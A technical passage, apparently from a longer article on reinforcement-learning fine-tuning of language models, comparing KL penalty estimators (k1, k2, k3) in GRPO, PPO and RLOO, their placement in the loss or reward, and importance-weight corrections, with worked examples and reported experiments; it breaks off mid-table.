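| Answer | π_ref | Reward | Reverse KL optimum | Forward KL optimum |
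|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.030 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | almost 1 | 0.955 |

Under reverse KL, A and B together keep about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the probability, so the policy will almost never produce them. Under forward KL, they keep about 4.5%. Both optima preserve the 2-to-1 odds between A and B because the two earn the same reward. As β shrinks, their combined share falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, it would be 0.9% under forward KL and about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ under reverse KL.

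The forward KL is much worse than the reverse KL at keeping out responses that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of 10⁻¹², and only D earns the reward, perhaps because the reward model has a flaw. With β = 0.05, D has a probability of 0.05% at the reverse KL optimum and 95% at the forward KL optimum. The forward KL penalizes the policy for taking probability away from A, B and C, and the penalty is the same whether that probability goes to a sensible answer or to gibberish. A policy that starts with D at 10⁻¹² would be unlikely to find it by sampling, but if the policy moved toward D in smaller steps, a forward KL penalty would do little to stop it.

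For responses with many tokens, the match with the forward KL is looser. GRPO sums k3 over tokens, so the average gradient is a sum of next-token forward KL gradients along text sampled from the policy. A true forward KL between responses would use text sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the summed gradient is not part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. The two optima are therefore exact for a single choice but only a rough guide for long responses. Summing k2 over tokens is also incomplete, because it leaves out how each token affects the KL of later ones.

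### Near the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos first tested the theory on a bandit problem, a single choice among 100 options, where they could compute the exact gradient. They drew the reference logits at random, added noise to them to get the starting policy, and estimated each gradient from four samples by default. As they increased the number of samples, the error of the k2 gradient kept falling, while the errors for k1 and k3 levelled off, a sign of bias. When they used the gradients to bring the policy back to the reference, k2 worked as expected and k3 worked more slowly. With k1 the divergence grew, probably because zero-mean noise moved the parameters at random.

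They then gave each option a random reward and started the policy at the reference. With k2, the policy moved towards the exponential tilt and ended closer to it as the sample size grew. With k3, it settled elsewhere, and larger samples brought it closer to βπ_ref/(λ − R) rather than to the tilt, so the optimiser was correctly solving a different problem.

Tang and Munos's first language-model experiment did not show this difference. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with a reward for a matching answer, and plotted reward against the KL from the starting model. The k2 and k3 gradients gave similar curves, while k1 reached a given reward at a higher KL. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal.

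The three-answer prompt supports that explanation. For the early policy (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), the reverse KL is 0.0057 and the forward KL is 0.0059. The average pushes on the three logits are (−0.048, 0.030, 0.018) with k2 and (−0.050, 0.030, 0.020) with k3. These differences are too small to detect in a training run. Once the policy reaches (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), the pushes on A's logit differ by a factor of two.

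Tang and Munos tested the opposite case, where the policy starts far from the reference, using distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The policy had 8 billion parameters and the reference had 70 billion. The loss contained only the divergence, with no reward. With k2 the reverse KL fell steadily, but with k3 it fell little. The test measured reverse KL, which k3 does not minimise, and a small model that cannot match a large one exactly will learn a different distribution depending on which divergence it minimises. The result therefore shows that k3 fails to reduce the reverse KL when the policy starts far from the reference, but not that the k3 model was worse at mathematics.

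### A strong penalty in mathematics training

Liu and colleagues compared the estimators with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.5, more than ten times DeepSeekMath's value. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics problems, then repeated the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter version. They made only one update per batch of eight responses to each of 32 problems, so the samples were always on-policy. The table gives average scores in per cent on mathematics benchmarks and on three general ones (ARC-c, GPQA and MMLU-Pro).

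| Training | 1.5B maths | 1.5B general | 7B maths | 7B general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

The k1 results fit the theory. On the smaller model, the training curves with k1 were nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty. On the larger model, the k1 run at first followed the run without a penalty, then suddenly moved further from the reference model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise k1 adds, which is plausible, but a single jump is weak evidence.

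k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with steadier rewards and slightly higher entropy. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer k2. However, k3 scored higher in every column of their benchmark results, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Both scored far below training without a penalty, so at β = 0.5, having a working penalty mattered far more than the choice between k2 and k3.

The comparison also uses the same β for k2 and k3, although a given β is a weaker restraint under k3 on tokens that have become more likely. With a smaller β, k2 might have produced the same distance from the reference and the same scores as k3. Tang and Munos separated the shape of the penalty from its strength by plotting reward against KL, and in their plots k2 and k3 looked alike near the reference.

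Much of the apparent gain in reasoning on the general benchmarks may come from learning the answer format. The untrained 1.5B model scored 3.5% on ARC-c, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among four options would give 25%, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form. A strong penalty would also slow down learning the format.

### When the gradient spikes

Two experiments found a much larger gap between k2 and k3. One, in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, used diffusion language models, which start from a masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. These models do not provide a probability for each token given the preceding ones, so the training method treats the whole response as one action and replaces its log-probability with a lower bound that can be estimated.

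The test task was 4×4 Sudoku. With k2, the reward rose steadily to the highest level of the three estimators. With k3, the reward stayed low, and both the KL estimate and the gradient had rare, extreme spikes. With k1, the model learned at first, but its reward then fluctuated violently and fell to zero partway through training. Its KL estimate went far below zero.

In theory, k1 adds only harmless noise. It probably failed here because the program made eight updates on each batch. After the first update, the samples no longer came from the current policy, so the average of ∇log π over them was no longer zero. Minimising k1 on such samples lowers the probability of the batch's responses without limit. Importance weights can correct for the stale samples.

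The k3 result also depends on the setting, because k3 is far noisier on whole responses than on single tokens. In the same paper, replacing k3 with k2 in diffu-GRPO, an earlier method that works token by token, hardly changed Sudoku accuracy. It went from 26.7% to 26.3% at a response length of 128 tokens, from 24.1% to 23.1% at 256, and from 15.9% to 18.8% at 512. The new method needed k2, but the change of estimator did not explain its advantage over diffu-GRPO.

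The other experiment used an ordinary left-to-right model and the usual sum over tokens. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent RAG*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with β = 0.04 to answer questions from supplied documents and list the documents it used. With k3, the gradient spiked to as much as 4.3 × 10⁶ in the middle of training. Stale samples cannot explain the spike, because they made only one update per batch. With k2, the KL stayed smooth and bounded, and the finished model scored better on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents.

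Ren and colleagues attribute the spikes to the factor δ − 1, which can be large enough to make that plausible. A single token with a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 10⁻⁷ under the policy has a multiplier of about minus one million. Such tokens may be more common than usual in their task, because it rewards a rigid output format that the starting model did not always follow. In mathematics training, Liu and colleagues saw larger fluctuations with k3 than with k2, but no collapse.

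### Bug or design

Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss a bug. They list GRPO's published pseudocode and two open-source training projects, TRL and Open Instruct, as examples of such losses. They contrast their view with that of Zhang and colleagues, who noticed at about the same time that k3 enforces the forward KL but discussed it as one possible design of the penalty.

The case for calling it a bug starts with why k3 is in the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO adopted it because it is an unbiased, low-variance estimate of the reverse KL, but neither property determines its gradient. The strength of the penalty depends on λ, a coefficient that programmers would expect to affect only the noise. The program also plots an estimate of the reverse KL while reducing a different divergence.

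This result is not necessarily bad, because the forward KL preserves a share of the reference model's answers at values of β where the reverse KL would eliminate them, and preserving varied answers is one purpose of the penalty. The two studies of forgetting, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, also measured the forward KL. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that k3 may suit a run that needs a milder constraint late in training. When the policy stays near the reference, the choice between forward and reverse KL makes almost no difference.

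Computing k3 from the policy's own samples is a poor way to get a forward KL penalty. The advantage of that penalty is that it protects answers the policy is abandoning, and those answers are missing from the samples. When the main danger is a flawed reward model, k2 is a better default for a penalty in the loss, because k3 barely resists a move towards text that the reference would never write. The OpenRLHF library now includes k2. A programmer who wants the forward KL at each token can sum π_ref·log(π_ref/π) over the vocabulary, if memory allows. The gradient on each logit is then π − π_ref, which lies between −1 and 1, so a rare token can't make it spike.

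## Putting the penalty in the reward instead of the loss

PPO-style RLHF multiplies the KL estimate for each sampled token by β and subtracts the result from the reward. No gradient flows through the estimate, so the penalty acts only through the policy gradient.

Putting a KL estimate k in the reward contributes the score-function part of the KL gradient, E[k·∇log π], but leaves out the path-wise part that the loss supplies. For k1, the score-function part is the complete gradient of the reverse KL, so k1 works in the reward even though it gives no penalty in the loss. With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

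### One response, two placements

Suppose a response has four tokens, with log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of 0.1, 0, 1.2 and −0.3. The table shows the weight each version of the penalty puts on each token's ∇log π, before scaling by β. Training lowers the probability of tokens with positive weights and raises it for tokens with negative weights.

| Token | Log-ratio | k1 in the reward | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
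|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.35 |

When the penalty is in the loss, a token's weight depends only on its own log-ratio. The second token gets a weight of zero because the two models give it the same probability. When the penalty is in the reward, the same token gets a weight of 0.9, the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. The later log-ratios are included because a different second token might have led to a context in which the models also gave the third token the same probability.

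This sum follows from the gradient of the sequence-level KL. Write ℓₜ for the log-ratio of token t. The gradient is the average of the response's total log-ratio times the gradient of its log-probability, and both are sums over tokens:

∇KL = E[ (Σₛ ℓₛ) · (Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ|y₍<t₎)) ]

Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of positions s and t. If s comes before t, ℓₛ is already fixed when the policy draws token t, and ∇log π(yₜ|y₍<t₎) averages to zero over that draw. These terms disappear, which leaves

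∇KL = E[ Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π(yₜ|y₍<t₎) ]

where T is the last position. Tang and Munos split this sum in two. The terms with ℓₜ alone add up to the next-token KL gradients, which is what k2 in the loss estimates. The remaining terms measure how a token affects the divergence of everything after it, and no per-token loss includes them. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that per-token losses give a partial gradient at best. Computing the exact sum over the vocabulary at each position does not help, because that calculation also treats the preceding text as given. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves the same result for a broad family of per-token penalties.

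The missing terms can change which policy training converges to. Suppose a response begins with one of two openings, X or Y, and then gives an answer. The reference model uses each opening half the time and answers correctly 10% of the time after X and 90% after Y. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. At this β the trained policy will answer correctly almost every time after either opening, but the KL divergence of its answers from the reference model's will be about log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, after X and only 0.1 after Y.

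With k1 in the reward, choosing X is penalized for the divergence that follows it. The optimum keeps the reference model's relative odds between equally rewarded responses, so the policy opens with Y 90% of the time. With k2 in the loss, the gradient for the opening depends only on the difference in expected reward, which is almost zero, so the policy keeps choosing X about half the time. Both policies are almost always right, but the total KL is 0.69 nats with the penalty in the reward and 1.20 nats with it in the loss.

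A penalty in the loss can include the later terms if it squares the response's total log-ratio instead of summing the squared log-ratios of individual tokens. The gradient of ½(Σₜ ℓₜ)² is the total log-ratio times the gradient of the response's log-probability, and this product averages to the full KL gradient. In Tang and Munos's distillation test, such full-sequence gradients reduced the KL faster than per-token losses did.

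The full gradient is noisier. If the log-ratios in a thousand-token response are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the first token's weight includes the whole sum. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average KL of other responses to the same prompt, removes part of this noise. PPO's value model provides a baseline for the reward and the penalty together.

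A KL penalty in the reward also penalizes length, because ending the response avoids all later penalties. With β = 0.05 and an average KL of 0.01 nats per token, a thousand extra tokens add a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. The per-token loss doesn't give the policy this incentive to stop early.

### Why k3 fails in the reward

For a single choice, the two parts of k3 add up to the gradient of the reverse KL. Since the path-wise part is the gradient of the forward KL, the score-function part has to be the difference:

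E[k3·∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

With k3 in the reward, training therefore minimises the reverse KL minus the forward KL. In the running example, with reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and policy (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), the logit gradient is (0.155, −0.129, −0.025) for the reverse KL and (0.300, −0.210, −0.090) for the forward KL. The difference is (−0.145, 0.081, 0.065). Gradient descent subtracts this difference, which makes A even more likely and B and C even less likely.

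The values of k3 explain why this happens. Answer C, which the reference gives ten times as often as the policy, has a k3 of 6.7, while A has only 0.07. As part of the reward, 6.7 is a penalty for giving C, which the policy can avoid by never giving that answer. With k1, the value for C is −2.3, so the policy gets a bonus for giving C. Negative values make k1 look odd as a measure of distance, but they move the policy back toward the reference.

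Clamping negative k1 values to zero, as AlpacaFarm does, removes the bonus for answers the policy gives less often than the reference model does, but still penalizes A. In the example, this pushes A's logit in the right direction, but only about a quarter as strongly as plain k1 does. Using k2 in the reward is worse because squaring the log-ratio penalizes the less frequent answers too. The table gives the average push on each logit for every combination. A penalty that works pushes A down and B and C up.

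| Configuration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k1 in the reward | −0.155 | 0.129 | 0.025 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.155 | 0.129 | 0.025 |
| k2 in the reward | 0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.300 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.145 | −0.081 | −0.065 |

The objective behind k3 in the reward has no lower bound. As the probability of C approaches zero, the reverse KL stays finite while the forward KL goes to infinity, so the reverse KL minus the forward KL falls without limit. No bounded reward can offset this, so the training problem has no best policy at any positive β. If C is the only correct answer and β is 0.05, the penalty pushes C down harder on average than the reward pushes it up once C's probability drops below about 0.4%.

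Near the reference, the two divergences almost cancel. For the early policy (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), k3 in the reward pushes A's logit up by 0.0017, while a correct reverse KL penalty would push it down by 0.048. A run can therefore look like a normal run without a penalty at first, but the push away from the reference grows as the policy drifts.

Sampling makes the updates in the later stage more extreme. If the probability of C falls to 0.0001, a response that gives C has a k3 of 992, and with β = 0.05 its reward drops by about 50. Suppose the program samples five responses per prompt and compares each with the average of the other four. If one response gives C, the other four each gain about 12 in advantage, whether or not they are correct. verl's cap of 10 on k3 would limit the penalty to 0.5 per token, but it would still discourage C.

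In responses with many tokens, the same problem appears at every position. *A Comedy of Estimators* derives the average gradient as the full sequence-level reverse KL gradient minus the next-token forward KL gradients, summed over the positions in text sampled from the policy. The forward KL part has no terms for a token's effect on later positions, because δ averages to 1 at each position whatever text precedes it.

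This may explain why the KL rose faster with k3 than with k1 in the LoRA experiment by Sun and colleagues, who put the penalty in the reward. Their k3 runs did not collapse, perhaps because β was small and LoRA limited the drift.

### The same estimator in both places

A program can add the estimate to the loss and also subtract it from the reward. The two contributions are then the path-wise and score-function parts, and for any unbiased estimator they add up to the gradient of the reverse KL. With k3 the missing half returns exactly. For a single choice, the weight on ∇log π is 1 − δ from the loss and δ − 1 − log δ from the reward, and

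(1 − δ) + (δ − 1 − log δ) = −log δ

This is the weight that k1 in the reward gives for every sample, not just on average. In a longer response, each token's weight is its own log-ratio plus the k3 values of the tokens after it, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also finds. When k1 is in both the reward and the loss, the loss term only adds noise. k2 is biased, so using it in both places does not give the KL gradient. In the running example, it pushes A down about half as hard as it should and barely changes C.

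The two halves add up to the KL gradient only if they have equal weights. The weights become unequal if the program divides the loss by the number of tokens in a response but not the reward term, or if it rescales the rewards but not the loss. The identity also assumes that the samples come from the current policy.

### When GRPO rescales the penalty

If the reward already contains the penalty, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation rescales the penalty too.

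If four correct responses each earn a task reward of 1 and have KL estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 7 nats, then with β = 0.001 their rewards after the penalty are 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.993. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.0019, so the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. With β = 0.1 the rewards are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, but the advantages are the same. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be zero. When every response earns the same task reward, the rewards differ only in β times the KL estimates, and β cancels when the differences from the mean are divided by the standard deviation.

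In this group, the penalty acts as though β were about 0.53. In a group where half the responses are correct, the standard deviation of the task reward is 0.5, so a β of 0.001 acts like 0.002. The penalty is more than 250 times as strong when the responses are all right or all wrong as when they are evenly split. Uniform groups become more common as the model learns to answer its training questions correctly.

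Dividing by the standard deviation also makes it hard for training to settle. At the best policy for a reverse KL penalty, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response. As the policy approaches that point, the differences in this quantity within a group shrink, but the division scales them back up, so the optimiser keeps taking full-size steps.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tested this arrangement on three Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, training on about 12,000 mathematics problems with five responses per problem. GRPO with the KL in the reward collapsed on all three. The paper's alternative calculates GRPO's advantages from the task reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios. This keeps the credit for later tokens and leaves the penalty out of GRPO's division.

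All three models trained successfully with that method, which supports the researchers' view that the normalisation caused the collapse. But the method also gives each token its own weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalisation. The researchers also compared the method with an ordinary KL loss on pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, and the results varied by model. With the largest model, the new method scored higher on all six benchmarks, including MATH500 (96.1% against 90.2%). With the 4-billion-parameter model, the KL loss scored higher on four of the six, including AIME 2025 (50.9% against 42.2%).

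Another solution is to skip the division. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation offers `scale_rewards=False` for this, and warns that the size of the updates then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) avoids the problem because it subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group without dividing. In the example with β = 0.001, the response with a KL of 7 nats would get an advantage of −0.004.

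*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) advises programmers to put k1 in the reward until libraries correct k3 in the loss. The advice suits PPO or RLOO, but following it in GRPO with the default normalisation recreates the setup that collapsed in the Qwen3 runs. The paper also treats k1 in the reward as equivalent to k2 in the loss, which is true only for a single choice. In longer responses, only k1 in the reward accounts for how a token affects the penalty on later tokens.

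The same book describes models that generate 256 tokens of garbage when all the responses in every group get the same score, and attributes this to the KL term being the only gradient left. That explanation seems incomplete, because a correct penalty acting alone would bring the policy back to the reference model, which normally writes fluent text. A penalty with the wrong sign or very noisy gradients would better explain the garbage.

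### Training with each combination

*A Comedy of Estimators* compares k1 and k3, each placed in the reward and in the loss. It starts with a small model of binary sequences for which the exact KL gradient has a formula. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, the estimated gradient had little bias with k1 in the reward and strong bias in the other three configurations. With k3, it also had high variance in both placements.

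The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. For each problem, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens each. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
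| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at 0.3 and 1 | Unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or full collapse at every β | Partial or full collapse at every β |

The collapse with k3 in the reward is the clearest result, since it happened on both models at all four penalty strengths, and the derivation predicts a push away from the reference. The results for k1 in the loss are less regular. Where Qwen's training was stable, it performed much as it did without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages to zero. The paper attributes the unstable runs to the noise that k1 adds. But that noise grows with β, and Llama was unstable at 0.05 and stable at 0.1, so chance may have played a part. The paper is also inconsistent about which Qwen runs were unstable, giving β as 0.3 and 1 in the text but 0.1 and 1 in a figure caption.

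Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward produced higher scores than k3 in the loss after 250 training steps with β = 0.05. The table shows the average relative gains on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH500 and MATH²) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

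These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 47.6% would be a 19% gain. Qwen gained more outside mathematics and Llama gained more within it, so the results do not support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks.

*A Comedy of Estimators* attributes the gains to the unbiased gradient, but the strength of the penalty could also explain them. Raising β lowered the scores in both configurations, so whichever one restrained the policy less at β = 0.05 would have had an advantage. The same β can allow different amounts of drift. In the running example, k3 in the loss pushes A down almost twice as hard as k1 in the reward. In long responses, k1 in the reward also includes the penalties on later tokens, so the derivation alone does not show which penalty was stronger in these runs.

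An appendix reports the forward KL from the base model and the policy's entropy at successive checkpoints of the Qwen runs. The forward KL was lower with k3 in the loss, and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. Both results would be expected if k1 in the reward constrained the policy less. However, k3 in the loss targets a forward KL, so it could reduce that measure more without being a stronger constraint overall. The appendix does not compare benchmark scores at equal KL, which would help separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. The researchers say these measurements do not explain the difference in performance.

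They also tested the prediction about using an estimator twice by training Qwen for 150 steps with β = 0.1 and either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss. Both runs performed about as well as k1 in the reward alone, and all three beat k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward alone did best in mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. So k3 can work well when the program includes both parts of its gradient. But the three better runs also shared the same average penalty, so this comparison can't settle whether the penalty's strength explains the difference. The two stable configurations ranked in the same order in the paper's asynchronous runs, which used samples from older policies.

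### What the libraries do

Some libraries have separate settings for where the penalty is applied and which estimator it uses, and the defaults differ. The table combines settings from verl's *Config Explanation*, the *GRPO Trainer* documentation and *A Comedy of Estimators*.

| Library | Penalty in the loss | k1 in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRL (GRPO trainer) | Set `beta` above its default of 0; uses k3 | Not part of the documented loss |
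| verl | Set `use_kl_loss=True`; defaults to k3 with a coefficient of 0.001 | Set `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | Set `use_kl_loss` | Leave `use_kl_loss` off and set `kl_estimator="k1"` |

With TRL's default of zero, a new GRPO run has no KL penalty. TRL also does not log the KL at that setting, so the user won't see how far the model has moved. verl also leaves the KL loss off by default, but its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* guide tells users to turn it on for GRPO.

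verl also accepts a plus sign after the estimator's name. With `k3+`, the program reports the value of k3 but differentiates k2, so the KL curve is unbiased and the gradient is correct for each token considered alone. It still omits the effect on later tokens.

In OpenRLHF, moving the penalty from the loss to the reward requires turning off `use_kl_loss` and changing the estimator from k3. Turning off `use_kl_loss` alone puts k3 in the reward, and training with that setup collapsed in every run on MATH.

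The usual coefficients are far smaller than those in that comparison. verl defaults to 0.001, and an example configuration for reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses the same value, which is one fiftieth of the smallest β in the MATH runs with RLOO. At 0.001, a divergence of 10 nats lowers a response's reward by 0.01, so the choice between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss may make little difference to the scores. A small β does not ensure a small effect when the penalty is in GRPO's normalised reward, because β cancels whenever all the responses in a group earn the same task reward.

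## Correcting the penalty when samples come from an older policy

The gradients derived so far are correct only if the responses come from the policy being updated. In most large runs, the responses come from an older version of that policy or from a slightly different one. GRPO's loss corrects the reward term for this difference with an importance weight, but does not apply that weight to the KL term.

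### Where stale samples come from

Generating long responses is slow, so a typical program samples a large batch, splits it into smaller ones and makes an update on each. The first update uses samples from the current policy, but by the last update the policy has changed several times. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives four updates per large batch as typical for GRPO.

Asynchronous training makes the samples even older. Some processors generate responses continuously while others train, so neither group has to wait. A response can therefore reach the trainer many updates after its generation began.

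Samples can also be off-policy before any update. Generation usually runs on separate software optimised for speed, and its probabilities can differ slightly from the training software's even when the parameters are identical. DeepSeek (2025) identifies two larger mismatches in training its DeepSeek-V3.2 model. V3.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the two programs may select different subnetworks for the same token. The generator may also sample only from the most likely tokens, while the trainer spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek records which subnetworks the generator used and which tokens it was allowed to sample, then applies the same selections during training.

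### The weight that GRPO leaves out

Suppose the current policy in the three-answer example is (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), but the samples come from an older policy, π_old = (0.86, 0.12, 0.02). The true KL to the reference is 0.234. Over these samples, k1 averages 0.158 and k3 averages 0.332. Each answer has the same k1 and k3 as before, but C now comes up twice as often as it would under the current policy, and it has a very negative k1 and a very large k3.

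The importance weight w = π/π_old removes this error. For any quantity f,

E_old[w·f] = Σ π_old · (π/π_old) · f = Σ π·f = E[f]

where E_old is an average over samples from π_old. The weights for A, B and C are 1.05, 0.75 and 0.5, and with them both k1 and k3 average 0.234 again.

For each token, GRPO maximises

min(w·A, clip(w)·A) − β·k3

where A is the advantage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that w multiplies the advantage but not k3, so the loss does not have the gradient of the KL-regularised objective that it appears to implement. Liu and colleagues describe the same omission as common wherever programs put the KL in the loss.

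A penalty in the reward largely avoids the problem, because w multiplies it as part of the advantage. Some error remains if the program computes the penalty only once, when it scores the batch. The log-ratio is then log(π_old/π_ref), which becomes outdated as the policy changes. In the example, this makes the average push on A about a fifth too weak.

Stale samples make k1 in the loss harmful instead of merely useless, which probably explains its collapse in the Sudoku runs. Its average gradient over them is

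E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old‖π)

so reducing the loss moves the policy further from the one that wrote the batch. This fits what happened when *A Comedy of Estimators* repeated its Qwen2.5-7B runs with four updates per batch. With k1 in the loss, training collapsed at every β, including values that had been stable with one update.

### Differentiating through the weight

The repair is to replace k3 with w·k3 and let the software differentiate both factors. The gradient of w is w·∇log π, so the product rule gives

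∇(w·k3) = w · [k3 + (1 − δ)] · ∇log π = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

Differentiating the weight produces the k3 inside the brackets. This k3 supplies the missing score-function part of the gradient, as does adding k3 to both the reward and the loss. The average over samples from π_old is then exactly the gradient of the reverse KL for a single choice.

This changes the gradient even when the samples are fresh. If π equals π_old, the weight w is 1 and the value of the loss stays the same, but the derivative of w is not zero. A run with one update per batch would therefore switch from the forward KL gradient to the reverse KL gradient. Treating w as a constant corrects for stale samples but keeps the forward KL gradient.

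The table gives the multipliers and average pushes for these versions on the stale samples.

| Version | Multipliers for A, B, C | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| k3 without a weight | 0.33, −2.33, −9 | −0.443, 0.264, 0.178 |
| k3 with w as a fixed number | 0.35, −1.75, −4.5 | −0.300, 0.210, 0.090 |
| k3 with w differentiated | 0.42, −0.90, −1.15 | −0.155, 0.129, 0.025 |

The same method works less well for the other estimators. With k1, the multiplier is w · [log(π/π_ref) + 1], and the extra 1 contributes zero to the gradient on average but adds noise. With k2, the gradient is wrong for the same reason that it is wrong when k2 is in both the reward and the loss. Liu and colleagues instead treat the derivative of the KL loss as a fixed coefficient and multiply it by the importance weight. For k2, the coefficient is log(π/π_ref), so the result matches the corrected k3 on every sample. For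 k3, the coefficient is 1 − δ, which still gives the gradient of the forward KL.

Zhang and colleagues explain the δ − 1 in k3 by showing that k3 estimates the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to 1. This version adds the reference's total minus the policy's total, which is zero for two probability distributions because both totals are 1. Multiplying δ − 1 by the weight w gives π_ref/π_old − w. The π_ref/π_old term does not depend on the current policy, and the gradient of −w removes the extra 1 that makes k1 noisier.

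### What a per-token weight does not correct

For responses of many tokens, w·k3 gives the right gradient for the next-token KL at each position, given the preceding text. Like the other per-token losses, it omits a token's effect on later tokens. Another problem is that the preceding text was sampled from π_old rather than the current policy.

In the earlier example, a response begins with X or Y and then gives an answer, and the KL of the answer is 2.30 nats after X and 0.11 after Y. Suppose π_old opened with X half the time, but the current policy does so only 10% of the time. The current policy's average KL for the answer is 0.33 nats. Weighting only the answer token corrects the answer probabilities but not the mix of openings, so the estimate is 1.20 nats. Correcting the mix also requires multiplying by the opening's weight, which is 0.2 for X and 1.8 for Y.

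A complete correction uses one weight for the whole response. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) gives an objective of this form, in which the weight multiplies both the advantage and the response's total log-ratio. Its gradient accounts for the preceding text and for the effect on later tokens. But the weight is the product of all the token weights, which becomes extremely noisy in long responses.

Suppose the logarithms of the token weights are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most tokens have changed in probability by less than 5%. Over a thousand tokens, the logarithm of the product of the weights has a standard deviation of about 1.6. A few responses dominate the average, and a batch of 64 is equivalent to only about five equally weighted responses. If the standard deviation per token is 0.1, the batch is equivalent to less than one.

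Per-token weights are much less noisy, but a token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 still gets a weight of 100. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much such outliers can hurt accuracy. In its experiment, a model with about a billion parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 updates on each batch of 256 responses. Final accuracy on two random seeds was 48.1% and 49.1% with no weights, 48.0% and 46.3% with unclipped token weights, and 53.8% and 52.1% with token weights clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. The clipped results were about the same as the 52.6% from on-policy training. The experiment did not separately test a weight on the KL term, but the same outliers would multiply that term too.

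DeepSeek's formula leaves the weight on the KL term unclipped, while Liu and colleagues recommend clipping it as PPO does. Clipping adds a small bias. Once a token's probability has moved by a fifth in the direction the penalty favours, the penalty stops contributing a gradient for that token until the next batch. If the probability moves the other way, the penalty still contributes a gradient.

### Has the correction helped in training?

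Zhang and colleagues used their derivations to build a family of methods called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). Some versions differentiate through the weight. The REINFORCE versions treat the weight and the penalty as fixed coefficients on ∇log π, chosen to give the same gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on 13,900 mathematics problems and compared RPG with GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest accuracy (%) at any point in training on two sets of competition problems, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

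| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
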